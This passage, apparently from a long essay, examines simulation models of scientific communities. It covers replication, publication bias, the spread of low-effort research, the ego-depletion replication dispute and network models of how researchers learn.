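The boundary testers' delay almost disappears when they are soft, but soft boundary testers depart from their strategy more often than the name suggests. By the formula in the appendix, a soft boundary tester who has m possible models with an added interaction proposes something else with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 25% when m is 3. When the consensus is the most complex model, m is 0, and she picks at random from all 14 models, as a maverick does. This helps explain why soft boundary testers are about as fast as mavericks. The comparison does show that the disaster happens only if almost nobody in the community ever tries a simpler model.

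The amount of noise also affects which community does best. In a version without replicators and with soft strategies, boundary testers did worst at the lowest noise level. At the highest, they found the truth fastest and were the best at keeping it, although no community did well. Heavy noise hides small effects, so the scoring criteria tend to select models that are too simple. A strategy that keeps proposing complicated models probably helps to correct this.

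### The proof that replication makes no difference

Devezer and colleagues also prove that the rate of reproducibility has no causal effect on how fast the community finds the true model, how well it retains that model or how much time it spends with it.

Suppose that the consensus is model i, that a scientist proposes model j, and that j beats i with probability w. If nobody repeats the experiment, j becomes the consensus with probability w. Now suppose that a replicator repeats it at the next step. Model j can end up as the consensus in two ways. It can win both times, in which case the replication succeeds, or it can lose the original experiment and win the replication, in which case the replication fails. The total probability is

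w × w + (1 − w) × w = w.

The community is exactly as likely to end up with model j as it was without the replication. The same holds for every pair of models, and these transition probabilities determine the rest of the community's long-run behaviour. The researchers extend the argument by induction to several replications in a row.

This works because the community always acts on its latest test. A replication overwrites the original result, so two experiments have the same effect as one. The scientists learn nothing from whether the two results agree.

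A community with even a little memory could do better. Suppose, as an illustration, that there are only two models, the true one and one with an unnecessary term. Under Akaike's criterion the true model wins about 84% of comparisons in large samples. A community without memory accepts the truth 84% of the time, with or without replications. Now suppose that the community replicates every experiment and changes its consensus only if the challenger wins both times. It abandons the truth with probability 0.16², or 2.6%, and returns to it with probability 0.84², or 70.6%. In the long run it accepts the truth

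0.706 / (0.706 + 0.026) = 96%

of the time. Under this rule replication matters a great deal, because a fluke has to happen twice before it changes the consensus.

Devezer and colleagues call the lack of memory "unsatisfactory". They considered letting the community keep a tally, but found no obvious rule for using it. If the consensus and a rival have won once each and the rival wins a third comparison, it is not clear whether the community should switch or wait for more evidence. Any such rule would also affect how reproducible the results are. They left memory out because the search strategies alone already produced results they did not fully understand. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) does model a community that keeps a tally of positive and negative findings.

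The word "causal" can also mislead. The proof shows that whether a particular replication succeeds does not affect the community's consensus. But the probability w determines both how often replications succeed and how the consensus changes. If every laboratory used larger samples, the true model would win more of its comparisons, replications of those comparisons would succeed more often, and the true model would be the consensus more of the time. A reform that raises reproducibility by improving experiments can therefore help even this community, though the higher reproducibility would be a side effect of the better experiments rather than the reason they help.

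Replications can still slow the search for the truth without contradicting the proof, because each one takes up a step in which somebody could have tested a new model. When 99% of the scientists are replicators, the community tests a new model only about once every 100 steps, so it takes a long time to find the truth.

### Correlations within and between communities

Over all the simulations together, reproducibility seems not to be a useful sign of truth, though it could have been one without being a cause of it. The rank correlation between reproducibility and time spent on the truth is −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. Communities with more reproducible results even tend to take slightly longer to find the truth, with a correlation of 0.26.

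The picture changes when one looks at each kind of community separately.

| Community | Correlation with time on the truth | Correlation with stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| All together | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Mostly mavericks | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Equal mix | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Mostly replicators | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Mostly theory testers | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Mostly boundary testers | −0.06 | −0.03 |

In four of the five communities, runs with more reproducible results also spend more time on the true model, and in two of them the relationship is fairly strong. It disappears in the pooled correlation of −0.02 because the boundary testers combine nearly perfect reproducibility with almost no time on the true model. The researchers chose to give boundary testers a fifth of the simulations, and a different choice of communities would have given a different pooled correlation, so this figure is weak evidence about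 science in general. Devezer and colleagues attribute the pooled correlations to differences between the dominant strategies, and present them only as evidence that the relationship is complicated.

The positive correlations probably come largely from differences in noise between runs. Among runs with the same search strategy, those with cleaner data have more decisive comparisons, which makes results easier to repeat and errors less likely. Reproducibility is therefore an indirect measure of data quality. It doesn't measure whether the community is testing the right models, so it has almost no correlation with the speed of discovery within any of the five communities (the strongest is −0.13).

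If this carries over to real science, the value of replication rates as evidence of truth depends on which fields are compared. If two branches of psychology search for theories in the same way and results replicate better in one, that is some evidence that it is closer to the truth. The same difference between two fields that search in very different ways would be much weaker evidence. Ranking the five simulated communities by reproducibility, for example, would put the boundary testers first.

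Devezer and colleagues worry that if journals and funders reward reproducible results, they may end up favouring researchers whose search strategy produces such results without producing discoveries. The simulation does not include journals or funders, so this is speculation, but it describes how a genuine correlation could break down once people start selecting for reproducible results.

The paper refutes the claim that reproducible results guarantee that science converges on true models. Most of its simulations still suggest that reproducibility and truth are related when the search strategy stays the same.

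### Innovation and diversity

The paper also concludes that innovation speeds up discovery and that a diverse community does best overall. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong within the simulation. In the runs with replicators, mavericks found the truth fastest at every noise level and for all three true models. The equal mix was nearly as fast, although only a quarter of its scientists were mavericks, because a few people who will propose anything are enough to keep a community from getting stuck.

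*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with a simulation in which scientists choose experiments instead of models. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, agents who chose experiments at random ended up with better theories than agents who tried to confirm a theory, refute one or settle a disagreement between two.

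The mavericks' success depends heavily on the small number of models, however. A scientist who guesses at random needs about as many guesses as there are models, which is fine with 14. If scientists could freely include or leave out each of 20 terms, there would be more than a million models, and mavericks would need more than a million steps on average. A strategy that builds on partial successes would then have a large advantage. Devezer and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the lack of memory may have exaggerated the value of mavericks, and that what a community really needs is an efficient search in which it can move easily from any model to any other. They also suggest that exploration matters most early on, and that a community close to the truth might do better to focus on confirming what it has found.

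The evidence for diversity is weaker than the paper's statement that it "optimizes" discovery. On every median in the table above, the mavericks did at least slightly better than the equal mix. In the version without replicators, at the lowest noise level, the equal mix was the fastest to find the truth under Schwarz's criterion, but the mavericks still spent more time on it. Averaged over all 14 possible true models, the shares of time on the truth were:

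| Community | Akaike's criterion | Schwarz's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly theory testers | 47% | 67% |
| Mostly mavericks | 41% | 72% |
| Equal mix | 36% | 62% |
| Mostly boundary testers | 25% | 48% |

The equal mix came third under both criteria, which the researchers attribute to its boundary testers. Its diversity did protect it against the worst outcomes. It was never the worst community on any measure, and the time it spent on the true model varied less between runs than the mavericks' time did. The researchers compare this to an investor who spreads money over many assets. An investor who knew which asset would do best would buy only that one, and a community that knew the best strategy would likewise not need the others. Real communities do not know this, and the best strategy changes with the noise level, so the case for diversity is still reasonable.

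In the simulations with replicators, communities spent a median of 27% of their time at the true model with Schwarz's criterion and 20% with Akaike's. The advantage disappeared when the true model was complex or the data were noisy. Schwarz's criterion is guaranteed to find the true model eventually only if the sample keeps growing, but the simulated scientists start again with 100 observations at every step.

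### How much the simulation says about real science

On a statistics blog, Dan, in *Dan's Paper Corner*, called the paper "fabulous" and said that its model was too simple, as every mathematical model is, but still very informative. He suggested adding incentives, questionable research practices, and flashy theories that survive although they are wrong. He also concluded that reforms aimed at making single experiments reproducible, including preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data), will probably be inefficient. The simulation cannot support his conclusion about preregistration, which is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, because the simulated scientists never do so.

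A commenter on the same post objected to treating replication as either a success or a failure, since an experiment usually has more than one result and statistical significance is very noisy. The simulation avoids significance tests, but it still reduces every experiment to a winner and a loser. A narrow win affects the consensus as much as a large one, so the community discards much of the information in its data.

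The University of Idaho announced the study under the headline *Reproducibility Does Not Equal Truth* (Cooper, 2019), but the text said more carefully that reproducibility "did not always correlate" with finding the truth. In *Q&A with Berna Devezer* (2026), Devezer complains that most colleagues who cite her work seem to read only the abstract or the conclusion. Such readers of this study would miss the correlations within communities and the effect of soft strategies, which are in the appendices.

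*What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that the results of simulations like this one do not justify conclusions about actual research, or even show how something could possibly happen, unless the modellers check that the results are robust. Devezer and colleagues made several such checks. The mavericks were still fast when the noise level and the true model changed, but the boundary testers were no longer slow when strategies changed from hard to soft. Devezer and colleagues also warn readers not to generalise from particular numbers, such as the time spent on the true model, and say that their cases may be extreme.

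These doubts weaken the positive advice more than the negative conclusion. One coherent example, however unrealistic, is enough to refute the claim that reproducible results guarantee convergence, and the three-model example does so without any simulation. Recommending more mavericks or more diversity requires evidence that real communities resemble the simulated ones. Finding out whether a real field has the boundary testers' problem would require checking which models its researchers compare, and especially whether anyone still tests the simpler explanations that the field has moved on from.

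## When replication sorts true hypotheses from false ones

In the 2019 simulation, each test result replaced the one before it, so replications could not change what scientists believed in the long run. Real scientists remember earlier results, and premise 4 of the argument is that they keep only the results that replicate. In most models of communities that remember earlier results, replication can separate true hypotheses from false ones, but it easily fails when scientists hide negative results or build careers on the number of papers they publish.

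### Keeping a tally

In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Richard McElreath and Paul Smaldino give every published hypothesis a tally, which is its number of published positive findings minus published negative ones. At each step a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or, with probability r, replicates a published one chosen at random. The other inputs are the base rate, the power, the false positive rate, and the probability that each kind of finding gets published.

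Let T(s) be the number of true hypotheses with tally s. If researchers publish everything, one round of replication changes T(s) by

k × [power × T(s − 1) + (1 − power) × T(s + 1) − T(s)],

where k is the share of published hypotheses that researchers replicate in that round. Successful replications bring hypotheses up from the tally below, failed ones bring them down from the tally above, and every replicated hypothesis leaves its old tally. New hypotheses enter at +1 or −1. For false hypotheses, the false positive rate replaces the power.

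Suppose researchers test a million new hypotheses, of which one in 1,000 is true, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. They publish the positive findings and then try to replicate them. The table shows the hypotheses that succeed every time.

| Tally | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (first study) | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| +2 | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
| +3 | 512 | 125 | 80% |
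| +4 | 410 | 6 | 98% |

Most of the false hypotheses drop out at the first replication. Of the hypotheses that fall back to zero, 160 are true and about 47,450 are false. McElreath and Smaldino compare this to chromatography, in which a solvent separates mixed pigments by carrying them along a strip of paper at different speeds.

The number of successes needed depends on the same factors that make the first study reliable or unreliable. In a more pessimistic scenario, with the same base rate but 60% power, a 10% false positive rate and few published failures, a hypothesis needs a tally of at least five before it is more likely true than false. The share of effort devoted to replication has surprisingly little effect on how far a given tally can be trusted. It mainly affects how many hypotheses reach a high tally.

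Researchers need to publish failed replications. If they publish only the successful ones, tallies never fall, and a hypothesis with a tally of three may also have a dozen unpublished failures. In the model's version of the example above, a tally has to reach about eight before nearly all hypotheses with that tally are true. Even a replication with 50% power helps separate true hypotheses from false ones, although it also lowers the tallies of many true hypotheses. Original studies with a 20% false positive rate hinder this sorting more than replications that often miss real effects.

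More controversially, the model implies that some results are better left unpublished. If researchers in the example published every negative finding about a new hypothesis, 95% of the hypotheses in the literature would have failed their first test, and replicators who chose at random would spend nearly all their time retesting them. McElreath and Smaldino suspect that the model overstates this problem, because it leaves out the effort researchers waste by unknowingly repeating one another's unpublished failures.

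Nissen and colleagues, who built a rival model, object that a tally discards evidence. One negative finding gives a tally of −1, and so does a record of three positive and four negative findings. But with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the single negative finding cuts the odds that the hypothesis is true to about a fifth, while the longer record raises them eightfold. Positive findings count for more because a false hypothesis rarely produces them. Suppressing results may therefore help a reader who has only the tally, but it would not help one who can see both counts. This objection seems right, and it undermines much of the case for selective publication. Repeated testing still separates true hypotheses from false ones, unless a shared error makes the false ones succeed as often as the true ones.

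### How many negative results have to be published

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens to a single claim until the community accepts it as fact or drops it. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually in different ways rather than by direct replication. They publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. This is publication bias, where a study's chance of being published depends on its result. Readers apply Bayes's rule to each published result without allowing for the bias.

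With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, each published positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, and each published negative result multiplies them by 0.21. Suppose that readers start out 50% sure of a claim, accept it once they are more than 90% sure, and drop it once they are less than 10% sure. One positive result makes them 94% sure, so they accept the claim. One negative result makes them 17% sure, and a second makes them drop it. These rules give the following chances that readers accept a false claim.

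| Negative results published | False claim accepted as fact |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 5% | 73% |

True claims are in little danger. Nissen and colleagues find that the community nearly always accepts them, whatever share of negative results gets published.

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence, for example by accepting a claim only at 99.9%. This helps only if each new publication lowers belief in a false claim on average. The share of published results that are positive, when the claim is false, is

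ω = α / [α + (1 − α)ρ],

where α is the false positive rate. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is then

ω × ln(power/α) + (1 − ω) × ln[(1 − power)/(1 − α)].

If this number is positive, research makes people more confident in the false claim. A longer series of studies makes the mistake more certain, just as a gambler with a small edge is more likely to come out ahead the longer he plays. Setting the expression to zero gives the smallest share of negative results that researchers must publish to prevent this.

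| Power | False positive rate | Negative results that must be published |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 9% |
| 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 25% | 29% |
| 80% | 25%, but readers assume 5% | 59% |

The last row shows p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report one that reaches significance, which raises the real false positive rate above the stated one. The figures are tipping points, and just above them many false claims are still accepted. In the simulations with 60% power and a 5% false positive rate, for instance, Nissen and colleagues put the share needed to make acceptance of a false claim unlikely at about 20%.

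The best evidence on the real share of negative results that get published comes from clinical trials, because companies have to register them. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator. Companies published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies (12.5%) as negative. They presented another five negative studies as positive. The 12.5% rate lies between the first two tipping points in the table. These studies show that publication bias can be strong enough to matter, but they don't show that the community accepted any particular false claim, because they tested different drugs.

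Readers who knew the size of the bias could correct for it. If they knew that only 5% of negative results appear in print, they would multiply the odds by 1.9 instead of 16 for each published success, and divide them by about 39 instead of 5 for each published failure. They could still use the published record to tell true claims from false ones, though more slowly. But readers rarely know how many studies are missing.

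Scientists may also become more willing to publish negative results as a claim becomes popular, because those results are then surprising. For example, evolutionary biologists once proposed that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative results appeared in growing numbers later. In a model by Nissen and colleagues, the scientific community accepted far fewer false claims when the chance of publishing a negative result rose with belief in the claim. They also point out that researchers may lose interest in a claim that keeps producing mixed results, so it is never accepted as fact.

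### When laboratories copy success

Both models take the quality of research as given. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, ask how that quality changes when researchers advance their careers by publishing a lot. They start by noting that statisticians have urged behavioural scientists to run larger studies since 1962. Yet across 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no improvement over time.

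Their simulation has 100 laboratories, all of them honest. Each has a power, usually fixed at 80%, and a level of effort from 1 to 100. Effort makes research more accurate but slower:

false positive rate = power / [1 + (1 − power) × effort],

chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort).

When laboratories test new hypotheses, they can publish only positive findings. At the end of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest accumulated rewards founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. One hypothesis in ten is true. The formulas imply the following for laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

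| Effort | False positive rate | New findings published per step | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory at the lowest level of effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one at the starting level of 75, so its methods spread. Average effort then falls to the lowest level, even if nobody cheats or notices the decline.

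Smaldino and McElreath then added replications under conditions that should have deterred careless work. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still collapsed, and fixing the share of replications at 25% or 50% of all studies only slowed the decline.

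To find out why, they compared careful laboratories (effort level 75) with careless ones (effort level 15) in a simpler version of the model without evolution. Once replications were common enough, the careful laboratories did better on average. But some careless laboratories were never caught, either because their findings happened to be true or because nobody tested the false ones, and those laboratories earned the highest rewards. Since the most successful laboratories started new ones, their methods spread even though most laboratories that used them did badly.

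This explanation may depend partly on details of the model. Replicators pick their targets at random from up to a million stored results, so they probably seldom test recent work from a laboratory that is still active. Concentrating on new findings would catch more careless laboratories while they are still active. Rewarding only the best of ten laboratories also favours those that take risks and get lucky, although Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) note in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that a later version with a less extreme rule gave similar results.

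Florian Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description, without looking at the original code, and found that one result was wrong. In the 2016 paper, laboratories that could evolve their own replication rate slowly raised it from 1% to about 8%. In the rebuilt model, the rate climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. An error in the original code had made the laboratories ignore their own replication rates.

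The rewards may explain why the replication rate rises and falls. Ignoring penalties, a study of a new hypothesis at the starting level of effort has a 12.5% chance of producing a publishable finding, which earns one point, while a replication always earns half a point. At the lowest level of effort, a new study succeeds 68% of the time, so it earns more on average than a replication. The surge in replication did not protect quality, because careless replications earned as much as careful ones and took less time. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath accepted the error and said that their conclusions still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error.

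Other models suggest that the decline is avoidable. In *The natural selection of good science* (2020), Stewart and Plotkin let laboratories spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Laboratories then return to high effort in their experiments, and false positives fall to a minimum, even without replication. Combining theory with replication can work better still. The formulas above partly explain why theory helps. If half of all new hypotheses were true, instead of one in ten, the least careful laboratory would publish less than three times as much as the careful one. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argue that publishing negative results, improving peer review and awarding some grants by lottery can also slow the decline while the pressure to publish continues.

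How closely the model describes real science is uncertain. Smaldino and McElreath admit that hiring committees also consider the quality and importance of a candidate's work, and that this may be enough to protect some fields. Their explanation could account for statistical power staying flat over five decades, but so could ignorance or a lack of money for larger studies. The model does refute the assumption behind premise 4 that more replication is bound to correct a field, because replications can expose individual false findings while the field produces new ones faster.

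### Averaging results instead of counting them

Scientists often combine studies in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their estimated effects, which uses more of the data than a count of successes and failures. If replications are exact, all of them are published and the method itself is unbiased, this average converges on the true effect. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, treats this as a modern version of Peirce's claim that scientific method corrects its own errors, and tests it with simulated communities of scientists. In his simulations, whether the average converges on the true effect depends on how the community is organised, including how much money it has for large samples, what its experimenters hope to find and what its journals will publish.

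A later extension of Romero's simulation sets the true effect at either zero or 0.41 standard deviations and uses studies with either 156 or 36 people per group. The larger studies have 95% power to detect the nonzero effect, and the smaller ones have 40%. When researchers publish all their results, the meta-analysis is accurate even with small samples.

If the true effect is zero and researchers publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published study with 36 people per group reports a large effect, because an estimate has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant. The average of 25 such studies is about 0.55. With larger studies, the average falls to about 0.25. Further replications would narrow the confidence interval without bringing either average closer to zero. A real effect of 0.41 is also overestimated, at about 0.65, if researchers publish only significant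 results from small studies.

The same simulation compares significance tests with Bayes factors, a form of likelihood ratio. Bayesian researchers hide results only if the Bayes factor is between 1/3 and 3, when the data don't clearly favour either hypothesis. They therefore publish strong evidence that an effect is absent, which researchers who rely on significance would leave unpublished. When the true effect is zero, the average effect the Bayesians publish is only slightly above zero. When the true effect is 0.41 and samples are small, the average is close to 0.41, or about 0.5 if they also hide results in the unexpected direction.

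The Bayesian advantage comes entirely from which studies get published. If every study is published, the two approaches give the same average, and once journals publish 20–30% of the non-significant results, both are about equally accurate. The advantage also depends on the assumption that Bayesian researchers would publish evidence against their own hypotheses. A company whose drug has no effect might prefer not to publish that result, whatever statistics it used.

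Bruner and Holman (2019), in *Self-correction in science*, reply that Romero gives up too early. Statisticians have developed ways to detect and correct for missing studies, and Bruner and Holman argue that a community can correct itself if it wants the truth and keeps improving these methods. This is a fair reply to the view that publication bias makes the truth unreachable. But the corrections can disagree, and choosing the right one requires some knowledge of how strong the bias is, which is what researchers were trying to find out.

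### Ego depletion

Psychologists have argued over the evidence for ego depletion for more than a decade, and their dispute involves nearly all of these problems. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a famous experiment published in 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes. Those allowed to eat only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the chocolate lasted about 19.

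Hundreds of studies followed, most of them conceptual replications with different tasks. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Few ideas in social psychology looked better supported by a simple count of successful results.

Romero (2019), in *Philosophy of Science and The Replicability Crisis*, describes how conceptual replications can make a false theory look robust. A researcher tries several experiments and publishes the one that works. Others read it, try variations and publish only the ones that work. Since nobody repeats the original experiment, researchers can always blame a failed variation on the changes they made. After some years the literature contains many different successes and no failures.

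An average of 0.62 could arise even if the true effect were zero. If only significant results in the right direction were published, studies with 28 people per group, roughly the usual size of an ego-depletion experiment, would report an average effect of about that size. But only one study in 40 would get such a result by chance, so 198 published successes would require more than 7,000 unpublished failures, which is hard to believe. Flexible analysis makes the explanation more plausible, because it creates false positives without so many hidden studies. Romero cites a simulation in which a combination of common practices raised the false positive rate to 61%. Selection could also have exaggerated a small real effect. The published record alone could not settle the matter. In 2015, Evan Carter and colleagues applied corrections for missing studies and found little evidence of any effect.

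Journals can avoid this bias by accepting studies before anyone knows the results. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues reported a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants. The more demanding version of the first task required people to respond to the letter "e" in a word except when another vowel was nearby. Its average effect on a later test of self-control was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

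Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that the experiment had not tested ego depletion properly. In earlier versions of the task, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit. The replication had left out that first stage, so perhaps it had required little self-control. The objection is reasonable in principle, because all 23 laboratories used the same procedure, and a shared error can hide a real effect as well as produce a false one. But it is hard to see why the effect would depend on such a detail when so many conceptual replications had found it with different tasks.

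Vohs then led a replication, published in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures. The planned analysis found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically significant, and the data were about four times as likely with no effect as with an effect of around 0.3. When the researchers included participants their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant. Another project that year, led by Junhua Dang with 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, used a different pair of tasks and found a small but significant effect of 0.10.

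These results are hard to reconcile with the average of 0.62 but fairly consistent with one another. If the true effect of such tasks is about 0.1, an experiment with 28 people per group has less than a 6% chance of finding it. If there is no effect, the chance of a significant result in the same direction is 2.5%, so each honestly reported success would only roughly double the odds that ego depletion exists. An experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.1.

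An effect of 0.1 is also hard to place in models that treat every hypothesis as either true or false. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* describes a model of publication bias that instead measures how often researchers get the direction of an effect right, so it matters little whether an effect is exactly zero or merely tiny. By that standard, the early researchers may have been right about ego depletion even if they were badly wrong about its size.

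Baumeister and colleagues still defend the theory of ego depletion. In a 2024 review they wrote that its replicability was now well established and that longer, more tiring tasks produce stronger effects. They also now explain the effect as people conserving their energy rather than running out of it. The claim about longer tasks could be correct, since the multi-laboratory studies mostly used short ones. But more successes from small studies would do little to support it unless readers could also see the studies that failed.

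## Dividing effort between repeating and searching

The three large ego-depletion projects tested about 7,400 people. Psychologists could instead have used those people to test other ideas about self-control, some of which might have been right. With each study, researchers choose between checking an earlier result and testing an untried alternative.

Suppose a field can run 1,000 studies and that, as in an earlier illustration, 10% of its hypotheses are true and every study has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If the field tests 1,000 hypotheses once each, it gets 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If it replicates every positive result, it can test only about 889 hypotheses, and it ends up with 57 true findings and 2 false ones that have succeeded twice. That is 43 fewer false findings, but also 23 fewer true ones. The field loses 9 of those 23 because it tests fewer hypotheses.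 It finds the other 14 but drops them when they fail to replicate, because a replication with 80% power misses one real effect in five.

Replication takes little effort on these numbers, mainly because few first studies are positive and need repeating. But the calculation assumes that scientists pick new hypotheses at random. In practice they pursue whatever looks promising on the evidence so far, and a little bad luck can then keep them from ever testing the right idea.

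### How a community abandons the better treatment

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who compare a well-understood treatment with a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, so at first only two of them, C and D, try the new one.

The new treatment really is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each therefore multiplies the odds that it is better by 2/3, and the two together multiply them by 4/9.

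| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before the trials | After both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four researchers now think the old treatment is probably better, so they all use it, and nobody collects data on the new one again. The bad luck that caused this was quite ordinary, since two such results in a row happen 16% of the time.

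Suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients. In each later trial with 1,000 patients, it will cure about 500, and in 95% of the trials it will cure between 469 and 531. Any hospital can therefore replicate the result almost perfectly, as often as it likes. But the researchers already knew the old treatment's success rate, and the new data are equally probable whether the new treatment is better or worse. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probabilities in the last column never change and the community keeps its false belief permanently.

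The simulated boundary testers also got reproducible results while learning little of the truth, but they forgot their old data and never tried simpler models. Zollman's researchers remembered everything and applied Bayes's rule correctly, but failed because they stopped doing the only experiments that could have corrected them. More replication would have helped only if they had repeated the two unlucky trials.

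Sharing results promptly did harm in this case. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better and would have tried it again. That second trial would have had a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, and a favourable result would have raised her estimate back to 66%.

### Speed and accuracy in networks

The example is a special case of a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each agent in a network sees only her own results and those of the agents she is linked to. In every round, each agent uses the treatment she currently prefers, then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule from the results she sees.

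Bala and Goyal proved that an infinitely long line of agents, who each see only their two immediate neighbors, is certain to learn the truth under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. The guarantee disappears if everyone can also see a small "royal family", because a run of unlucky results in that family can mislead everyone at once.

Zollman simulated small communities to test whether this also happens in finite populations. The agents started with random beliefs, and the new treatment was always better. A run ended when every agent had returned to the old treatment or was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. Zollman compared three networks, running each 10,000 times at every community size. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and see only their two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to all the others, and in a complete network every agent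 is linked to every other.

The cycle was the most reliable network, while the complete network was the least reliable but by far the fastest. Zollman found the same pattern when he simulated every possible network of six agents. Networks with more links tended to be less reliable. Depending on the network, the agents found the truth in roughly 80–90% of runs and took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average to find it.

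More links make a community settle on a treatment faster, but also make it more likely to abandon a better new treatment, because each batch of results reaches more people. When only one of six agents was still using the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to lose that last user in the next round. A sparse network keeps both treatments in use for longer, as a few mavericks would. This trade-off between speed and reliability arises only when the new treatment is better, since every network eventually settles on the old one if that is better.

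### When less communication helps

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any setting of the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappears.

The original simulations assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1% of the time. With a gap that small, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients on the new treatment will be misleading, with fewer than half the patients cured. That share falls to about 25% if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and to about 5% if it works 52.5% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that in communities of ten agents who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the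 new treatment's success rate was 51%, and zero when it was 52.5% or more.

Larger communities also gain less from sparse communication, because they collect more data in each round. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, a delay few patients would accept for such a small gain in reliability.

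Sparse communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, which in this model means that the treatments are very similar, the community is small, or each agent collects few data at a time. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by hiding some of it. They suggest instead that some researchers should keep investigating an unpopular option, or that the community should require a minimum amount of data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either remedy would have saved the new treatment in the four-person example without hiding C's result from D.

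A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the first remedy. Its agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle still performed better when agents rarely did this, but the complete network performed better when they did it often. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

It is hard to say which real fields resemble the fragile communities. Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups searched for high payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better at difficult searches. A survey by Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex". O'Connor (2023), in *Modelling Scientific Communities*, concludes that most models of this kind are best used together with empirical research. We can be more confident that the trap exists than that the advice about communication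 is right, because the trap requires only a community that stops testing whatever looks worse.

### Replicating before or after publication

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) compares two ways of choosing which results to replicate. In the first, researchers replicate every significant result themselves and publish only those that are significant again. In the second, they publish every significant result straight away, and other researchers replicate only the ones that interest them.

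The simulated world is a grid of 100 possible experiments, of which about nine would study a real effect. Researchers run 100 experiments chosen at random, usually with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Each finding then gets a citation count drawn from a distribution fitted to 1,665 psychology articles, and the community tends to be interested in findings whose counts are in the top tenth. Citation counts are unrelated to truth in the simulation, and Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that these counts do not predict replicability in psychology either.

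The expected outcomes are easy to work out if exactly one finding in ten is interesting.

| | Replicate first | Publish first |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that researchers run | 112 | 101 |
| Original findings that they publish | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Share of those findings that are true | 96% | 61% |
| Interesting findings that replicate | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both communities confirm the same number of interesting findings, but the one that publishes first needs about ten fewer studies, which agrees with the simulation. Waiting until a finding attracts interest avoids repeating the nine out of ten that nobody will use.

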